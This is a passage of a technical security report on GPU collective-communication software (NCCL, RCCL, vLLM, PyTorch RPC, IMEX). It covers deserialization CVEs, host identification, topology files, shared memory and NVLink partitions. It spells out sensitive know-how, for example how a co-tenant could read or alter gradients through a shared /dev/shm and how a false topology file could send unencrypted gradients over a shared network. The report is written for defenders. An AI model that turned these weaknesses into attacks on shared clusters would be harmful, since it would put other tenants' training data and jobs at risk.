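- The machine is connected to some network other than the isolated one.
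- The operator relies on --kv-ip to keep the other network out.

Red Hat's products meet none of these conditions by default. In *CVE-2025-47277*, Red Hat attributes its lower rating to the particular deployments an attack needs and to assumptions about which networks to trust. The 9.8 score reflects what an attacker can do to an exposed server, while Red Hat's Moderate rating takes into account how few servers would be exposed. An operator who uses PyNcclPipe on a machine with two networks should go by the 9.8.

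Red Hat also points out that its containers have a single network interface, so --kv-ip can't restrict anything there. The fix in 0.8.5 would make no difference on such a machine, and the operator has to control access with network rules instead.

Despite the name PyNcclPipe, this vulnerability was in vLLM's control channel, not in NCCL, which carried the GPU data and never loaded a Python object. vLLM would have had the same vulnerability if it had used another library for the GPU data and kept that control channel.

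vLLM has had other vulnerabilities caused by loading pickles from the network. OSV's *vLLM deserialization vulnerability in vllm.distributed.GroupCoordinator.recv_object* (2025) describes one in a function that receives objects from other ranks, in version 0.6.0. OSV's *vLLM Deserialization of Untrusted Data vulnerability* (2025) describes another in a message queue, in version 0.6.2. Both entries carry a score of 9.8. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026) records a further case, CVE-2025-30165, in which an attacker who takes over the primary host can compromise the rest of the deployment. An attacker without control of that host might get the same result by redirecting its traffic on the local network, which binding a socket to the right interface would not prevent.

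vLLM's developers now repeat PyTorch's warning in their own documentation. vLLM recommends a dedicated, isolated network for its machines, with firewall rules that open only the necessary ports.

### Searching for NCCL in the vulnerability record

Three web searches on 6 December 2026 found no NVIDIA security bulletins or CVE entries naming NCCL. This is limited evidence, because the searches did not include the US National Vulnerability Database's search tool or GitHub's advisories for NCCL. They also did not cover AMD's bulletins on RCCL or the record for Gloo, so they don't show whether vulnerabilities have been disclosed in either library.

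Intel has disclosed at least one vulnerability in oneCCL, affecting versions before 2021.6. The library could search for files in an unsafe location, which might let someone with an account on the machine gain higher privileges. So a collective-communication library can get its own vulnerability entry, at least for a flaw of this kind.

NVIDIA's own pages aren't enough to determine which NCCL vulnerabilities have been disclosed. NVIDIA lists its bulletins by product, such as CUDA Toolkit or GPU Display Driver, and a bug in NCCL might be listed under a larger package that contains it. The page where NVIDIA thanks outside researchers gives CVE numbers without products. Since October 2025, NVIDIA has also published bulletins on GitHub, but only for some products at first, so its website is still the place to look for a complete list.

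NVIDIA publishes vulnerabilities in software that works closely with NCCL. heise online's *Nvidia plugs security holes in AI software* reports bulletins from August 2025 for six projects, including Megatron-LM. A year later, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026) covered Unified Fabric Manager, NVIDIA's tool for managing InfiniBand networks. The aggregator stack.watch counts 34 NVIDIA vulnerabilities for 2024, 174 for 2025 and 418 for 2026 up to the second half of November. Aggregators can misfile entries, but that probably doesn't explain such a large rise. Researchers are clearly examining NVIDIA's software, and NVIDIA is willing to assign identifiers to the vulnerabilities they find.

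### Disputed flaws in PyTorch RPC, and one in PMIx

PyTorch's remote procedure call (RPC) framework is designed to let one process ask another to run a function and return the result. It doesn't check who sent the request. The developers had already documented this behaviour when it was reported.

Researchers have reported this as a vulnerability at least three times. One report, CVE-2024-48063, concerned RemoteModule, which runs part of a neural network on another machine. The entry still exists, but multiple parties dispute it because the behaviour is intended, according to Tenable's *CVE-2024-48063*. Another, CVE-2024-7804, concerned how PyTorch versions up to 2.3.1 load function objects, according to Red Hat's *Bug 2353598 (CVE-2024-7804)* (2025). GitHub published an advisory with the same description on 20 March 2025 and rated it critical. GitHub withdrew it thirteen days later because,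 according to GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-4vmg-rw8f-92f9* (2025), it "describes known functionality of PyTorch".

The third, CVE-2024-5480, was rejected. In *1 High-Security vulnerability found in Black Duck scan*, a thread on PyTorch's developer forum, a user reports that a security scanner flagged PyTorch 2.2.2 for remote code execution through RPC, and that upgrading to 2.4.1 gave the same result. Someone replied that the scanner might be flagging CVE-2024-5480, and that PyTorch's security policy might be why it had been rejected. If so, no upgrade would have helped, because there was nothing PyTorch's developers wanted to fix.

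OSV's *PYSEC-2024-259* (2024) lists PyTorch 2.5.0 as the version that fixed the RemoteModule problem, although the entry also describes the behaviour as intended. The version number probably comes from the original report, which covered releases up to 2.4.1. A scanner using this entry would treat 2.5.0 as safe, even if it still runs whatever a peer sends.

NVIDIA treated a similar weakness as a vulnerability in FLARE, its toolkit for federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together without sharing their data. GCVE's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data* lists CVE-2026-24186, from April 2026, in which a malicious message could make FLARE load untrusted data and possibly run code. It affects all versions before 2.7.2. As in PyTorch RPC, the receiver trusts an object that arrives over the network. Organisations use FLARE because they don't fully trust one another, so NVIDIA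 couldn't reasonably tell them to accept messages only from trusted peers.

In scientific computing, PMIx does roughly the job that TCPStore does for PyTorch. It is the process-management layer through which MPI processes learn their ranks and exchange addresses. In 2023 the OpenPMIx developers fixed CVE-2023-41915, a flaw in versions before 4.2.6 and in 5.0.0. When the library ran with root privileges, a local user could exploit a race condition to take ownership of other users' files. The developers did not defend this as intended behaviour. Even if the processes of a job trust one another, an ordinary user of the cluster must not be able to take over root's files.

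| Disclosure | Software | What the attacker could do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-41915 | OpenPMIx | Take ownership of files | Fixed in 4.2.6 and 5.0.1 |
| CVE-2024-5480 | PyTorch RPC | Run code | Number rejected |
| CVE-2024-48063 | PyTorch RemoteModule | Run code | Disputed as intended behaviour |
| CVE-2024-7804 | PyTorch RPC | Run code | GitHub withdrew its advisory |
| CVE-2025-47277 | vLLM PyNcclPipe | Run code | Fixed in 0.8.5 |
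| CVE-2026-24186 | NVIDIA FLARE | Possibly run code | Fixed in 2.7.2 |

### Few flaws, or few numbers?

One explanation for the lack of entries is that NCCL has few flaws to report, and some evidence supports it. Its bootstrap messages are short records with a fixed layout, so they give an attacker far less to exploit than a pickle does, and a root listener is open only briefly. With hundreds of NVIDIA vulnerabilities published in 2026, one might also expect a serious and obvious flaw in such a widely used library to have been reported by now.

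However, some NCCL weaknesses, such as the gaps in the early bootstrap, never seem to have received a CVE number. Version 2.16.2 probably stopped outsiders from exploiting those gaps, but its vague release notes gave administrators little reason to think that older versions needed replacing.

The alternative explanation is that vendors class such weaknesses as documented behaviour, and the table supports this. The outcomes depend much more on whether the software broke a limit that its users had reason to rely on than on the severity of the attack. vLLM's operators relied on --kv-ip, FLARE's users on protection from one another, and PMIx users on the boundary between ordinary accounts and root. The three PyTorch reports all involved running code, which is usually worse than taking ownership of a file, but PyTorch had told its users to expect no protection. NVIDIA has likewise told NCCL's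 users to provide a secure network, so a report that NCCL accepts an unauthenticated peer on an open network would probably get the same reply that PyTorch gave about its store.

This explains reasonably well why weak authentication and unencrypted traffic have no numbers, but it explains much less about ordinary programming errors, such as a malformed record that makes a rank write outside its own memory. NVIDIA could well assign a number to such an error even under its present assumptions, so the absence of any is weak evidence that nobody has reported one. Few people may also have looked, because testing the library properly takes several GPUs and often several machines, which many independent researchers don't have.

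The optional TLS build will provide a better test of why the disclosure record is so thin. NVIDIA tells operators who enable it to expect encrypted sockets, so bypassing the encryption would break a security boundary that NVIDIA itself set. If researchers find a bypass and NVIDIA publishes it without a CVE number, that would be strong evidence that the record is thin because of NVIDIA's reporting habits.

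Vulnerability scanners are of little use for this problem. They compare installed versions with published vulnerabilities, so they can pass a cluster whose TCPStore is open to the whole office network. An administrator can check for this exposure by trying to connect to port 29500, or whichever port the job uses, from a machine outside the job.

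## How the library decides which peers share a machine

Direct GPU access and shared host memory normally work only within one machine, so NCCL must determine whether two ranks are on the same machine before it chooses a transport for them. It relies on the descriptions that the ranks exchange during bootstrap and has no outside record to check them against.

### What each rank reports

Five parts of these descriptions determine which ranks NCCL treats as close to one another. main-horse's *Intra-machine Topology Analysis*, a commentary on older NCCL code, shows the first four, and newer versions add the NVLink IDs:

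| Field | Where the rank gets it | What a match with a peer triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Host hash | Hostname and the kernel's boot ID | NCCL considers direct GPU access and shared host memory |
| Process hash | Process number and process namespace | If the host hashes also match, NCCL treats both ranks as one process |
| GPU bus address | GPU driver | If the host hashes also match, setup stops with a duplicate-GPU error |
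| Shared-memory device number | The directory /dev/shm | If the host hashes also match, NCCL can use shared host memory |
| NVLink cluster and clique IDs | GPU driver | If both IDs match, NCCL considers direct GPU access even between machines |

A hash here is a 64-bit number computed from text. The process hash includes an identifier for the process namespace, which is a container's own numbering of processes, because processes in different containers can have the same number. main-horse's *single machine ncclsend and ncclrecv process* shows that older code grouped ranks as one process only when their host hashes and process hashes both matched. Ranks in one process can use each other's memory addresses directly.

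The library compares shared-memory device numbers to account for containers. According to NVIDIA's *runtime and mpi issues*, NCCL traditionally creates its shared memory segments in /dev/shm. Docker normally gives each container its own /dev/shm, so two ranks on one machine may not be able to open each other's segments. A comment in Debian's *utils.cpp*, a file from a 2022 version of RCCL, gives this as the reason for comparing device numbers. The library can't use the number to tell two machines apart, though, because each kernel assigns its own and two similar servers may well use the same one.

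RCCL then tries direct GPU access, shared host memory and the network, in that order, and uses the first transport whose check passes. If none passes, setup fails with the error "No transport found". The direct-access check in Debian's *model.cpp* first rejects any pair with different host hashes. NVIDIA's newer NCCL code makes an exception for machines connected by NVLink. The newer code also rejects direct access between ranks on one machine if their /dev/shm device numbers differ.

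Both Debian files belong to a simulator that lets developers test RCCL's choices on imaginary machines. The simulator describes the ranks with made-up values, including the same /dev/shm device number for every rank. A copy of the selection code accepts these values, as it would accept false values from a real rank.

### From namespace files to the boot ID

NCCL's developers changed how the library identifies machines after the old method proved unreliable with containers. In *Why NVLINK doesn't work across the containers in the same node* on GitHub, a user had started two containers on one machine with several shared namespaces, including those for the network and hostname. NCCL 2.4.8 still sent data between them over the network instead of NVLink.

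An NCCL maintainer explained that version 2.4.8 read files in /proc/self/ns, where Linux lists the namespaces a process belongs to. Depending on the setup, two containers on the same machine could look like two machines. The user's containers probably still had separate mount namespaces, which give each container its own view of the file system. The maintainer said newer versions read the kernel's boot ID instead, which is "more reliable".

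The boot ID is a random number that Linux generates each time it starts. It is unique to every running kernel, according to the manual page *sd_id128_get_boot(3)*. Containers on one machine share its kernel and therefore its boot ID. Each virtual machine runs its own kernel, so NCCL treats two virtual machines on the same physical server as separate machines.

However, NCCL joins the hostname and the boot ID before computing the host hash, as does the sample code in NVIDIA's *Examples*. Docker gives each container a different hostname by default, so two containers on one machine look like two machines unless the operator gives them the same hostname. This seems intentional, since a comment in the sample describes the value as unique for "both bare-metal and container instances".

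If the sample code can't read the boot ID, it uses the hostname alone. Machines with the same hostname, such as "localhost", would then match.

An accidental match between two different strings is extremely unlikely. A cluster of 10,000 machines has about 50 million pairs. If the hash spreads its values evenly, the chance that any pair matches is

5 × 10⁷ ÷ 1.84 × 10¹⁹ ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹²,

or about one in 370 billion. NVIDIA uses a simple hash called DJB2a, which isn't designed to resist deliberate collisions. A stronger one would add no security here, because a hostile rank can send any number it likes without computing a hash at all.

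A user can override the host identity with the variable NCCL_HOSTID. AMD's *RCCL environment variables* describes it as a string from which RCCL generates the host hash, and in NVIDIA's source code it replaces both the hostname and the boot ID. Two containers therefore appear to be on the same machine if their values match and on separate machines if they don't. AMD's longer guide, adapted from NVIDIA's, omits the variable, so an administrator who checks a job's settings against that guide could overlook it.

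### Two machines taken for one

Suppose servers A and B each have two GPUs, at bus addresses 17:00.0 and 65:00.0. Ranks 0 and 1 run on A, and ranks 2 and 3 run on B. A copied job template sets NCCL_HOSTID to "node1" on both servers, so all four ranks report the same host hash.

NCCL finds ranks 0 and 2 at the same bus address on what looks like one machine, so it logs "Duplicate GPU detected" and stops. Servers of the same model usually have their GPUs at the same addresses, so this check will catch most such mistakes. However, the message refers to the GPUs, so the user may take some time to trace the error to the variable.

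The check misses the mistake if no two ranks report the same address. Suppose the job has two ranks, one using A's GPU at 17:00.0 and the other using B's GPU at 65:00.0. Each server also has a GPU at the other rank's address, so rank 0 can find a local GPU at rank 1's address and treat it as rank 1's. NCCL may then choose direct GPU access or shared host memory and try to open memory that exists only on the other server, and setup would probably fail. This is an inference from the code, whereas the duplicate-GPU error is documented.

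The process hashes could also match, with worse results. Outside containers, Linux normally uses the same process namespace identifier on every machine, so two processes with the same process ID would have the same process hash. If the host hashes also matched, NCCL would treat both ranks as one process and use a memory address from one server on the other. The job would probably crash, possibly after corrupting its own memory.

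This error could come from a copied NCCL_HOSTID, an unreadable boot ID, or several virtual machines restored from one snapshot of a running machine. The restored machines would keep the original's boot ID, and its hostname unless something changed it. A hostile rank could also copy another rank's host hash, which every member of the communicator receives. This could stop the job, but it wouldn't give the rank access to memory on a machine where it isn't running.

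### One machine taken for two

The job usually still works if NCCL makes the opposite error and treats two ranks on the same machine as if they were on different ones. For example, if ranks 0 and 1 run in two containers with different hostnames, NCCL uses the network instead of shared host memory and, normally, instead of direct GPU access too. The sums are still correct, but they take longer.

The data also becomes easier to intercept, because it now passes through a network interface, unencrypted by default, instead of staying on NVLink. If both containers use the host's network, TCP traffic between them normally stays inside the kernel. With separate container networks or RDMA cards, the data may pass through a virtual bridge or a physical switch that other people can monitor.

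NCCL also can no longer detect a duplicate GPU, because that check requires matching host hashes. If an operator mistakenly assigns the same GPU to both containers, setup can continue. AMD warns that ranks sharing a GPU can exhaust its resources and hang. The warning is about the experimental setting that deliberately allows sharing, but ranks sharing a GPU by mistake would compete for the same resources.

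Even when NCCL recognises that two containers share a machine, it may not use the fast path between their GPUs. In the same GitHub thread, another user ran a modified build of NCCL 2.5.7 in two containers, each with one V100 GPU. The containers shared the host's hostname, and NCCL correctly used shared host memory. It moved 32 MiB in about 8.8 milliseconds, or 3.8 gigabytes a second. A single NVLink connection on a V100 can carry about 25 gigabytes a second in each direction.

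The log shows that NCCL didn't use NVLink because the driver inside the container couldn't find the other GPU when rank 0 looked it up by its bus address. The maintainer said that a rank could in theory detect its own GPU's link to the other GPU, but not the other GPU's links to the rest, so it couldn't build the whole graph. Before version 2.5, the GPUs exchanged this information. The maintainer had also tried forcing direct access between containers, but CUDA returned an error.

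Better identification made one case worse for a while. A participant reported that containers on one machine could communicate through sockets in 2.4.8, but a newer version failed. The maintainer acknowledged a crash in 2.6.4, which already had a fix.

Ranks on one machine use local sockets to give each other access to GPU memory. Since version 2.29, NCCL has had a setting that controls whether it uses Linux's abstract sockets for this, and it is on by default. AMD warns that this setting can prevent communication between containers on one machine, for example when they have different network namespaces.

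### From the PCI tree to rings and trees

Knowing which ranks share a machine doesn't tell NCCL how its GPUs and network cards connect to one another. It works this out by building a map, called the topology. Hu and colleagues note that the official documentation doesn't describe this process clearly, so the details come mainly from the source code:

1. NCCL looks for an XML file that already describes some or all of the machine. The variable NCCL_TOPO_FILE can name one. Otherwise NCCL loads /var/run/nvidia-topologyd/virtualTopology.xml if it exists.
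2. It finds each GPU in the PCI tree, the branching bus that connects devices to a processor. Starting from the GPU's bus address in Linux's /sys directory, it goes up through the switches until it reaches the processor, and adds each device to the XML description with its type, link speed and link width.
3. It gets the GPU's NVLink connections from the driver and adds those.
4. It adds the network cards, also from /sys.
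5. Ranks with the same host hash exchange their XML descriptions and merge them into one. On a system where NVLink connects several machines, all the ranks in the same NVLink domain do this.
6. NCCL turns the description into a graph and computes the paths between GPUs and network cards. main-horse's *path calculation* shows that it then removes GPUs it can't reach and cards it doesn't need, and computes the paths again.
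7. It searches the graph for rings and trees that use the available links well. The ranks compare results and settle on the lowest values found, so that they all run the same plan.

In the example that main-horse reproduces, the GPU at 17:00.0 connects to processor 0 through three PCI switches, at 15:00.0, 13:00.0 and 11:00.0. It also has twelve NVLink connections, two to each of six NVLink switches. NCCL will strongly prefer the NVLink connections to the PCI route.

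The merge in step 5 addresses the limitation from the container thread. Every rank used to try to examine all the GPUs on its machine, but in the newer code each rank examines its own GPU and shares the results, much as the maintainer had suggested. The drawback is that a rank's map now also depends on what neighbouring ranks report.

NCCL keeps running when the map has gaps. If it can't read a file in /sys, the older code logs a message ending in "ignoring" and continues with a blank value. If an NVLink connection leads to a device that isn't visible inside a virtual machine, the code treats the device as an NVLink switch. Both choices help jobs run in restricted environments, but they also mean that a wrong map causes no immediate error.

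The map also covers the network between machines. In a blog post, NVIDIA describes ranks exchanging fabric IDs, 64-bit values that the network plugin supplies. NCCL passes these values back to the plugin, without interpreting them, to determine how two network cards connect, so the result is only as accurate as the plugin.

### What a false topology file could change

A virtual machine often hides or rearranges the PCI tree, so a cloud provider can legitimately supply a topology file that describes the real hardware. For this to work, the file has to take precedence over what NCCL detects. In the older code, NCCL reads a link speed or device type from /sys only if the file doesn't give one. It also skips NVLink detection for a GPU whose connections are in the file, and doesn't compare the file with the hardware.

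A bad file can most easily affect the job's speed. If it understates the link speeds, NCCL would plan slower or fewer rings. Since the ranks settle on the lowest values, a bad file on one machine could slow the whole job. The results would still be correct, so a user might blame the network for months.

A false file could also change the path that data takes. By default, NCCL uses direct GPU access only up to a certain distance, for example between two GPUs behind the same PCI switch. It has a similar limit for GPUDirect RDMA, in which a network card reads GPU memory without first copying the data to host memory. If a file put two neighbouring GPUs under different CPUs, NCCL might copy their data through shared host memory, where different access rules apply.

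The choice of network card matters more for security. main-horse's *establishment of data communication link transport* shows that older code used the topology both to choose the card and to decide whether to use GPUDirect. Suppose a server has one card on a private GPU network and another on a network it shares with other customers. A topology file that listed the second card as closer to the GPU could lead NCCL to choose it, and unencrypted gradients would then cross the shared network. The file couldn't send them to an address the attacker chose, because the ranks get each other's addresses during bootstrap.

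An incorrect topology file could also, in theory, cause wrong results. One of NCCL's protocols, LL128, sends data in units of 128 bytes and relies on each unit arriving whole. AMD warns that enabling it on unsupported hardware can corrupt data. NCCL enables LL128 based partly on the link types in the topology, so a file that described PCI connections as NVLink could lead NCCL to use it where it isn't safe. This risk is inferred from AMD's warning and NCCL's code, not from a reported failure.

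The documented problems with topology files are milder. In version 2.27.3, NVIDIA fixed a setup failure that occurred when NCCL_TOPO_FILE was used on multi-node NVLink systems, according to GitLink's *Compare commits* (2025). On these systems, the map that NCCL can write to a file covers every machine in the NVLink domain, but an input file must describe only one, so an administrator has to cut the saved map down before loading it in the next run.

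Version 2.27.3 also improved the checks for buffer overflows in the code that handles the graph. The release notes don't list possible causes. An overflow might come from a malformed topology file or, since ranks now merge their descriptions, from a malformed description sent by another rank. It would be more serious than a slow path because an overflow can sometimes let an attacker run code.

To plant a false file, an attacker must be able to set the job's variables or write to the default location. On an ordinary server, only root can normally write there. In a container, whoever built the image may have put a file at that path, and NCCL would load it even if no variable is set.

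The diagnostics in NVIDIA's *NCCL Release 2.31.2* could help find such a file. One set compares the GPUs, the state of NVLink and the NCCL variables across ranks, and another tests the connections between GPUs. Both are off by default. The comparison will show a variable that differs on one machine, but not a wrong value that every machine shares. By default, NCCL also ignores differences in the number of network cards available to each rank, so a file that hides a card on one machine may not stop the job.

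### NVLink domains and "soft" partitions

NVLink once connected GPUs only within a single machine. NVLink switches can now connect many machines into one NVLink domain, so a host hash no longer shows which GPUs can reach each other directly. NVIDIA's *High-Speed Fabric Management* describes the GB200 NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs in one domain. By default the rack is a single partition, so all 72 can potentially communicate.

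NCCL identifies these domains by two values, a 128-bit cluster UUID and a clique ID, which NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2026) lists for every GPU. Both normally come from Fabric Manager, NVIDIA's software for controlling the switches. If two ranks report the same pair of values, NCCL treats them as part of one NVLink domain even when their host hashes differ.

A job can override both values. NCCL_MNNVL_UUID takes a 64-bit number, which NCCL copies into both halves of the UUID, and NCCL_MNNVL_CLIQUE_ID takes a 32-bit number. Setting the clique ID can create what AMD, in its edition of NVIDIA's guide, calls a "soft" partition. If a job has 16 ranks in one rack and gives half of them clique ID 1 and the other half clique ID 2, NCCL uses NVLink within each group of eight and another transport, normally the network, between the groups. This lets users test how a job would run on two smaller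 systems.

A soft partition doesn't protect one customer from another. It only affects how ranks in the same job treat each other, and ranks in different jobs never compare clique IDs. If customer A sets the variable to 1, neither customer B's job nor the switches receive that value. In GitHub's *How can I identify level1 nvswitch and level2 nvswitch in NCCL*, a developer explains that the switch hardware and Fabric Manager handle the switching, and that it is opaque to NCCL and CUDA. Setting the variable therefore doesn't change what access the hardware allows.

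A soft partition can even expose more of a job's data, because traffic between the two groups moves from NVLink to the network. NCCL reports no error, since the job's settings specify this arrangement. Since version 2.27.3, however, NCCL stops the job by default if NVLink setup fails. NVIDIA made this change to prevent jobs from falling back unnoticed to a much slower network, but it also keeps data off a network that the operator may not have secured.

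The opposite override gives ranks in different NVLink domains the same two values, which would make NCCL attempt direct access that the hardware can't provide. The job would most likely fail during setup. It wouldn't gain access to another domain, because multi-node NVLink also needs a working IMEX domain, a service that administrators configure to let machines share GPU memory. To separate customers within one rack, an administrator has to create several NVLink partitions in the fabric, where a job's variables can't change them.

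## Shared memory and direct GPU access

When two ranks run on the same machine, NCCL normally gives each access to some of the other's memory. The operating system and the GPU driver determine which other processes can reach that memory. Where NVLink connects several machines, the IMEX service and the NVLink switches also help control this access.

### How a rank shares its memory

NCCL can share memory between processes on one machine through three kinds of object:

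| Shared object | Who creates it | How the peer gets access | What guards it | After a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File in /dev/shm, for host memory | A rank's process | Receives the file's name and opens it | The file's owner and permissions | The file stays if NCCL hasn't yet deleted its name |
| Legacy handle to GPU memory | The process that allocated the memory | Receives the handle and asks the driver to open it | Secrecy of the handle and the driver's checks | The driver reclaims the memory |
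| File descriptor for host or GPU memory | The process that allocated the memory | Receives the descriptor over a local socket | Normally, only a process that holds the descriptor can pass it on | The memory lasts until every process using it has ended |

The file in /dev/shm is ordinary memory with a file name. Debian's *shm_unlink* manual page describes /dev/shm as the usual location of a dedicated file system for shared memory objects. NVIDIA's published source code lets only the file's owner read or write it, which keeps out a co-tenant with a different account but not another job running under the same account.

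NCCL deletes the file's name once the peer has opened the file, and the kernel frees the memory when both processes end. If a rank crashes before NCCL deletes the name, the file stays behind. It probably contains no gradients, because the ranks haven't started exchanging data, but it takes up space. An error message in NVIDIA's guide shows a segment of 4,194,660 bytes. Docker normally limits a container's /dev/shm to 64 MB, so fifteen abandoned segments of that size would leave too little room for another, and the next NCCL job in that container would fail to start.

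Cleaning up shared memory too early also causes failures. The system manager systemd may delete a user's shared memory when it treats the user as logged out, and it doesn't always count a Slurm job as a login. NCCL can then crash during setup because its file is missing. NVIDIA tells administrators to turn off this clean-up and let Slurm's end-of-job scripts do it. If they turn it off without setting up those scripts, abandoned files will accumulate.

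Newer versions of NCCL can avoid the file in /dev/shm by allocating host memory through CUDA. NVIDIA made this the default in version 2.24 for systems with a recent enough driver. The CUDA method depends on NUMA support, which identifies the memory close to each processor, and Docker disables that support by default. Since version 2.26.5, NCCL has tested the CUDA method and used /dev/shm if it doesn't work. NCCL is therefore most likely to use /dev/shm in containers, where operators are also most likely to share it between jobs.

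### Containers that share too much

Docker normally gives each container its own /dev/shm. An operator can remove this separation by sharing the host's inter-process communication (IPC) namespace, as AMD's example command for RCCL does, or by mounting the host's /dev/shm in several containers.

Suppose customers A and B each have a container on one server, both containers run as the same root user, and both use the host's /dev/shm. File permissions then can't stop B's processes from opening a shared-memory segment that belongs to A's job. They would have to open it before NCCL deletes its name, but would keep access afterwards. B could read or change gradients as they passed through the segment, and any changed values would be included in the sum. This follows from Linux's permission rules rather than from a demonstrated attack. The time available to open a segment is brief, but B gets another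 chance whenever PyTorch creates another communicator during the job.

Sharing the host's network weakens the file-descriptor method too. By default, NCCL passes descriptors over abstract sockets, which have no file permissions. Linux separates these sockets only by network namespace, so two containers on the host's network can see each other's sockets. An operator who shares the network only to make RDMA work may not expect it to affect GPU memory.

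Some operators share the host's IPC namespace only because Docker's default 64 MB limit on /dev/shm is too small. NVIDIA recommends raising the limit with `--shm-size=1g`, which leaves each container with its own /dev/shm. If a job needs several containers on one machine, the operator can let them share an IPC namespace with each other but not with the host. Separate user identities add protection if someone later misconfigures the namespaces.

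### What a handle gives away

A handle lets one process use GPU memory that another process allocated. NVIDIA's *Interprocess Communication* describes how the owner gets a handle from CUDA and sends it to the peer by any ordinary means, and how the peer's driver turns it into a usable address. The legacy handle doesn't name a recipient. The guide explains how to open one but not which user or container checks the driver makes, so it is safest to treat the handle as a secret.

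The legacy interface can also share more than the programmer intended. CUDA may place several small allocations in one larger block, and a handle to any of them shares the whole block. If a process shares a 512 KB buffer and keeps private data in the next 512 KB, the peer may be able to read both. NVIDIA warns of information disclosure and recommends sharing only allocations whose size is a multiple of 2 MiB. The newer interface lets a program choose which allocations can be shared.

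In most jobs the peer is a trusted rank, so the extra access does no harm. How much a hostile rank would gain depends on how the job uses NCCL. Hu and colleagues found that NCCL 2.19.1 moves data between processes through an intermediate buffer, so a peer doesn't need access to the application's own arrays. Ranks in the same process skip the buffer, but they aren't protected from each other anyway.

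Newer features make that buffer a weaker barrier. NVIDIA's *Device-Initiated Communication* describes a way for a program's own GPU code to read and write peer GPUs' memory directly, and AMD's *Device-Initiated Communication* documents the same feature for RCCL. Up to NCCL 2.28.3, the variable NCCL_P2P_LEVEL, which limits direct access to GPUs within a certain distance, also restricted this feature, but it no longer does. NVIDIA designed the variable for performance, but an administrator who set it to keep GPUs out of each other's memory now needs another control.

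### Sharing GPU memory between machines

A handle for use on one machine means nothing to another machine's operating system. On systems such as the GB200 NVL72, CUDA therefore uses fabric handles, and the IMEX service (short for import/export) helps the machines resolve them. NVIDIA's *Overview* of the service describes the process:

1. A process on machine A allocates GPU memory and requests a fabric handle. A's driver gives the memory an address on the NVLink network.
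2. The process sends the handle to a process on machine B through NCCL or MPI.
3. B's process gives the handle to its own driver. The IMEX services on the two machines communicate over TCP so that B can get the address information it needs.
4. B's GPU reads and writes A's memory over NVLink.

Both processes also need permission to use the same IMEX channel, which Linux represents as a device file. CUDA otherwise refuses to create or import the handle, according to a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *cuDeviceGetAttribute shows i can use fabric handle, but actually i cannot*. Channels separate users rather than jobs, so two jobs run by the same user can share memory. A platform that runs every customer's job under one service account would need to restrict the device files for each container instead.

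An administrator can easily defeat this separation by accident. According to NVIDIA's *IMEX Channels*, the driver uses the lowest-numbered channel that a user can open. If an administrator gives channel 1 to one user and channel 2 to another but leaves channel 0 open to everyone, both users will use channel 0, and their private channels will have no effect. NVIDIA's example of creating the default channel produces a channel 0 that anyone can open, which is fine on a single-user system. On a system with several users, each user should have access to exactly one channel, and its number should be the same on every machine.

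Even on a shared channel, another user needs the fabric handle. But NCCL sends handles unencrypted by default during setup, so someone who can read that traffic may be able to get one.

Schedulers can assign the channels automatically, though their defaults differ. In NVIDIA's guidance for Slurm, the plugin switch/nvidia_imex separates jobs within one NVLink domain. Kubernetes' *ComputeDomains* describes a driver that by default runs separate IMEX services for each ComputeDomain, the group of machines that runs one workload. If administrators run IMEX directly on the hosts, all workloads in the same IMEX domain share channel 0 unless someone enables an experimental feature. AWS avoids the problem in its setup script for Slurm by requiring each job to have exclusive use of its machines, which also prevents one job from restarting IMEX while another is using it.

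### IMEX on the network

The IMEX services trust one another much as NCCL's ranks do. NVIDIA's *IMEX Service Config Options* lists authentication and encryption as off by default, and both TLS and GSSAPI (an interface commonly used with Kerberos) are available as options. Each service has a list of its peers' IP addresses, but an address doesn't cryptographically prove identity. NVIDIA doesn't describe what a machine posing as a peer could do. Since the service exchanges memory mappings between machines, administrators have good reason to turn on authentication or keep the service's ports on a management network.

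IMEX uses port 50000 for its peers and port 50005 for status queries. Both are in the 50000–51000 range that NVIDIA gives as an example for limiting Linux's random ports for NCCL. If an administrator uses both sets of values, NCCL could take a port that IMEX needs, and a firewall rule that opens the range for NCCL also opens IMEX's ports. By default, responses to status queries include each GPU's identifiers and whether encryption is on. Administrators can withhold those details, but IMEX then can't perform some of its consistency checks.

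NVIDIA's *Deployment Models* describes running IMEX for a whole NVLink domain, for one partition or for a single job. The per-job version contains failures best. The example Slurm script for it gives each job a port calculated from its job number, to reduce the chance that jobs communicate by mistake. The calculation has only 16,384 possible results, so the port, like a job number used as a magic value, can prevent accidental communication but can't stop a deliberate attack.

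A crash leaves more behind when memory is shared between machines than when it is shared within one. If machine A loses contact with machine B, by default A's IMEX service doesn't clean up the memory they shared until B comes back. NVIDIA's *Connections, Quorum, and Clean up* adds that after an unclean shutdown, IMEX reads a saved list of machines that had imported its memory and waits for them to reconnect. This delay is sensible because B might otherwise keep using an address after A had given the memory to another job, but it also means one lost machine can hold up a restart. Administrators can set a time limit, but they should first make sure the missing machine has stopped.

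### Partitions in the switches

IMEX runs on the same machines as the jobs, so it is only as secure as those machines. A customer with administrator rights could change the channel files or replace the service. NVLink partitions don't have this weakness because the switches enforce them. According to NVIDIA's switch manual, GPUs in different partitions have no communication path between them.

NVIDIA's *NVLink Partition Management* adds that every GPU belongs to at most one partition and that partitions don't share links. It says the scheduler and IMEX often provide enough isolation, and warns that changing partitions disrupts running jobs. Relying on the scheduler and IMEX is reasonable for colleagues with ordinary accounts on one cluster. A provider that rents out whole machines with administrator rights should use partitions, since a customer could bypass any protection on the machine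 itself.

NVLink partitions take different forms on different systems. NVIDIA's management tool NICo lets customers manage their own partitions, but only on GB200 machines, according to NVIDIA's *NVLink Partitioning*. On single servers with NVLink switches, hypervisors can provide similar partitions for virtual machines. *Topology-Aware Multi-GPU VM Placement* (Denneman, 2026) describes how VMware's vSphere uses Fabric Manager to find and activate partitions for different tenants.

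### Leaks between tenants

A co-tenant that can't access a job's memory may still learn something about the job from the hardware they share. Heavy use of a link or cache slows down its other users, and the co-tenant can measure the delay. This is called a side channel. In a covert channel, the sender cooperates by creating delays in an agreed pattern, for example to get a secret out of a job that has no network access.

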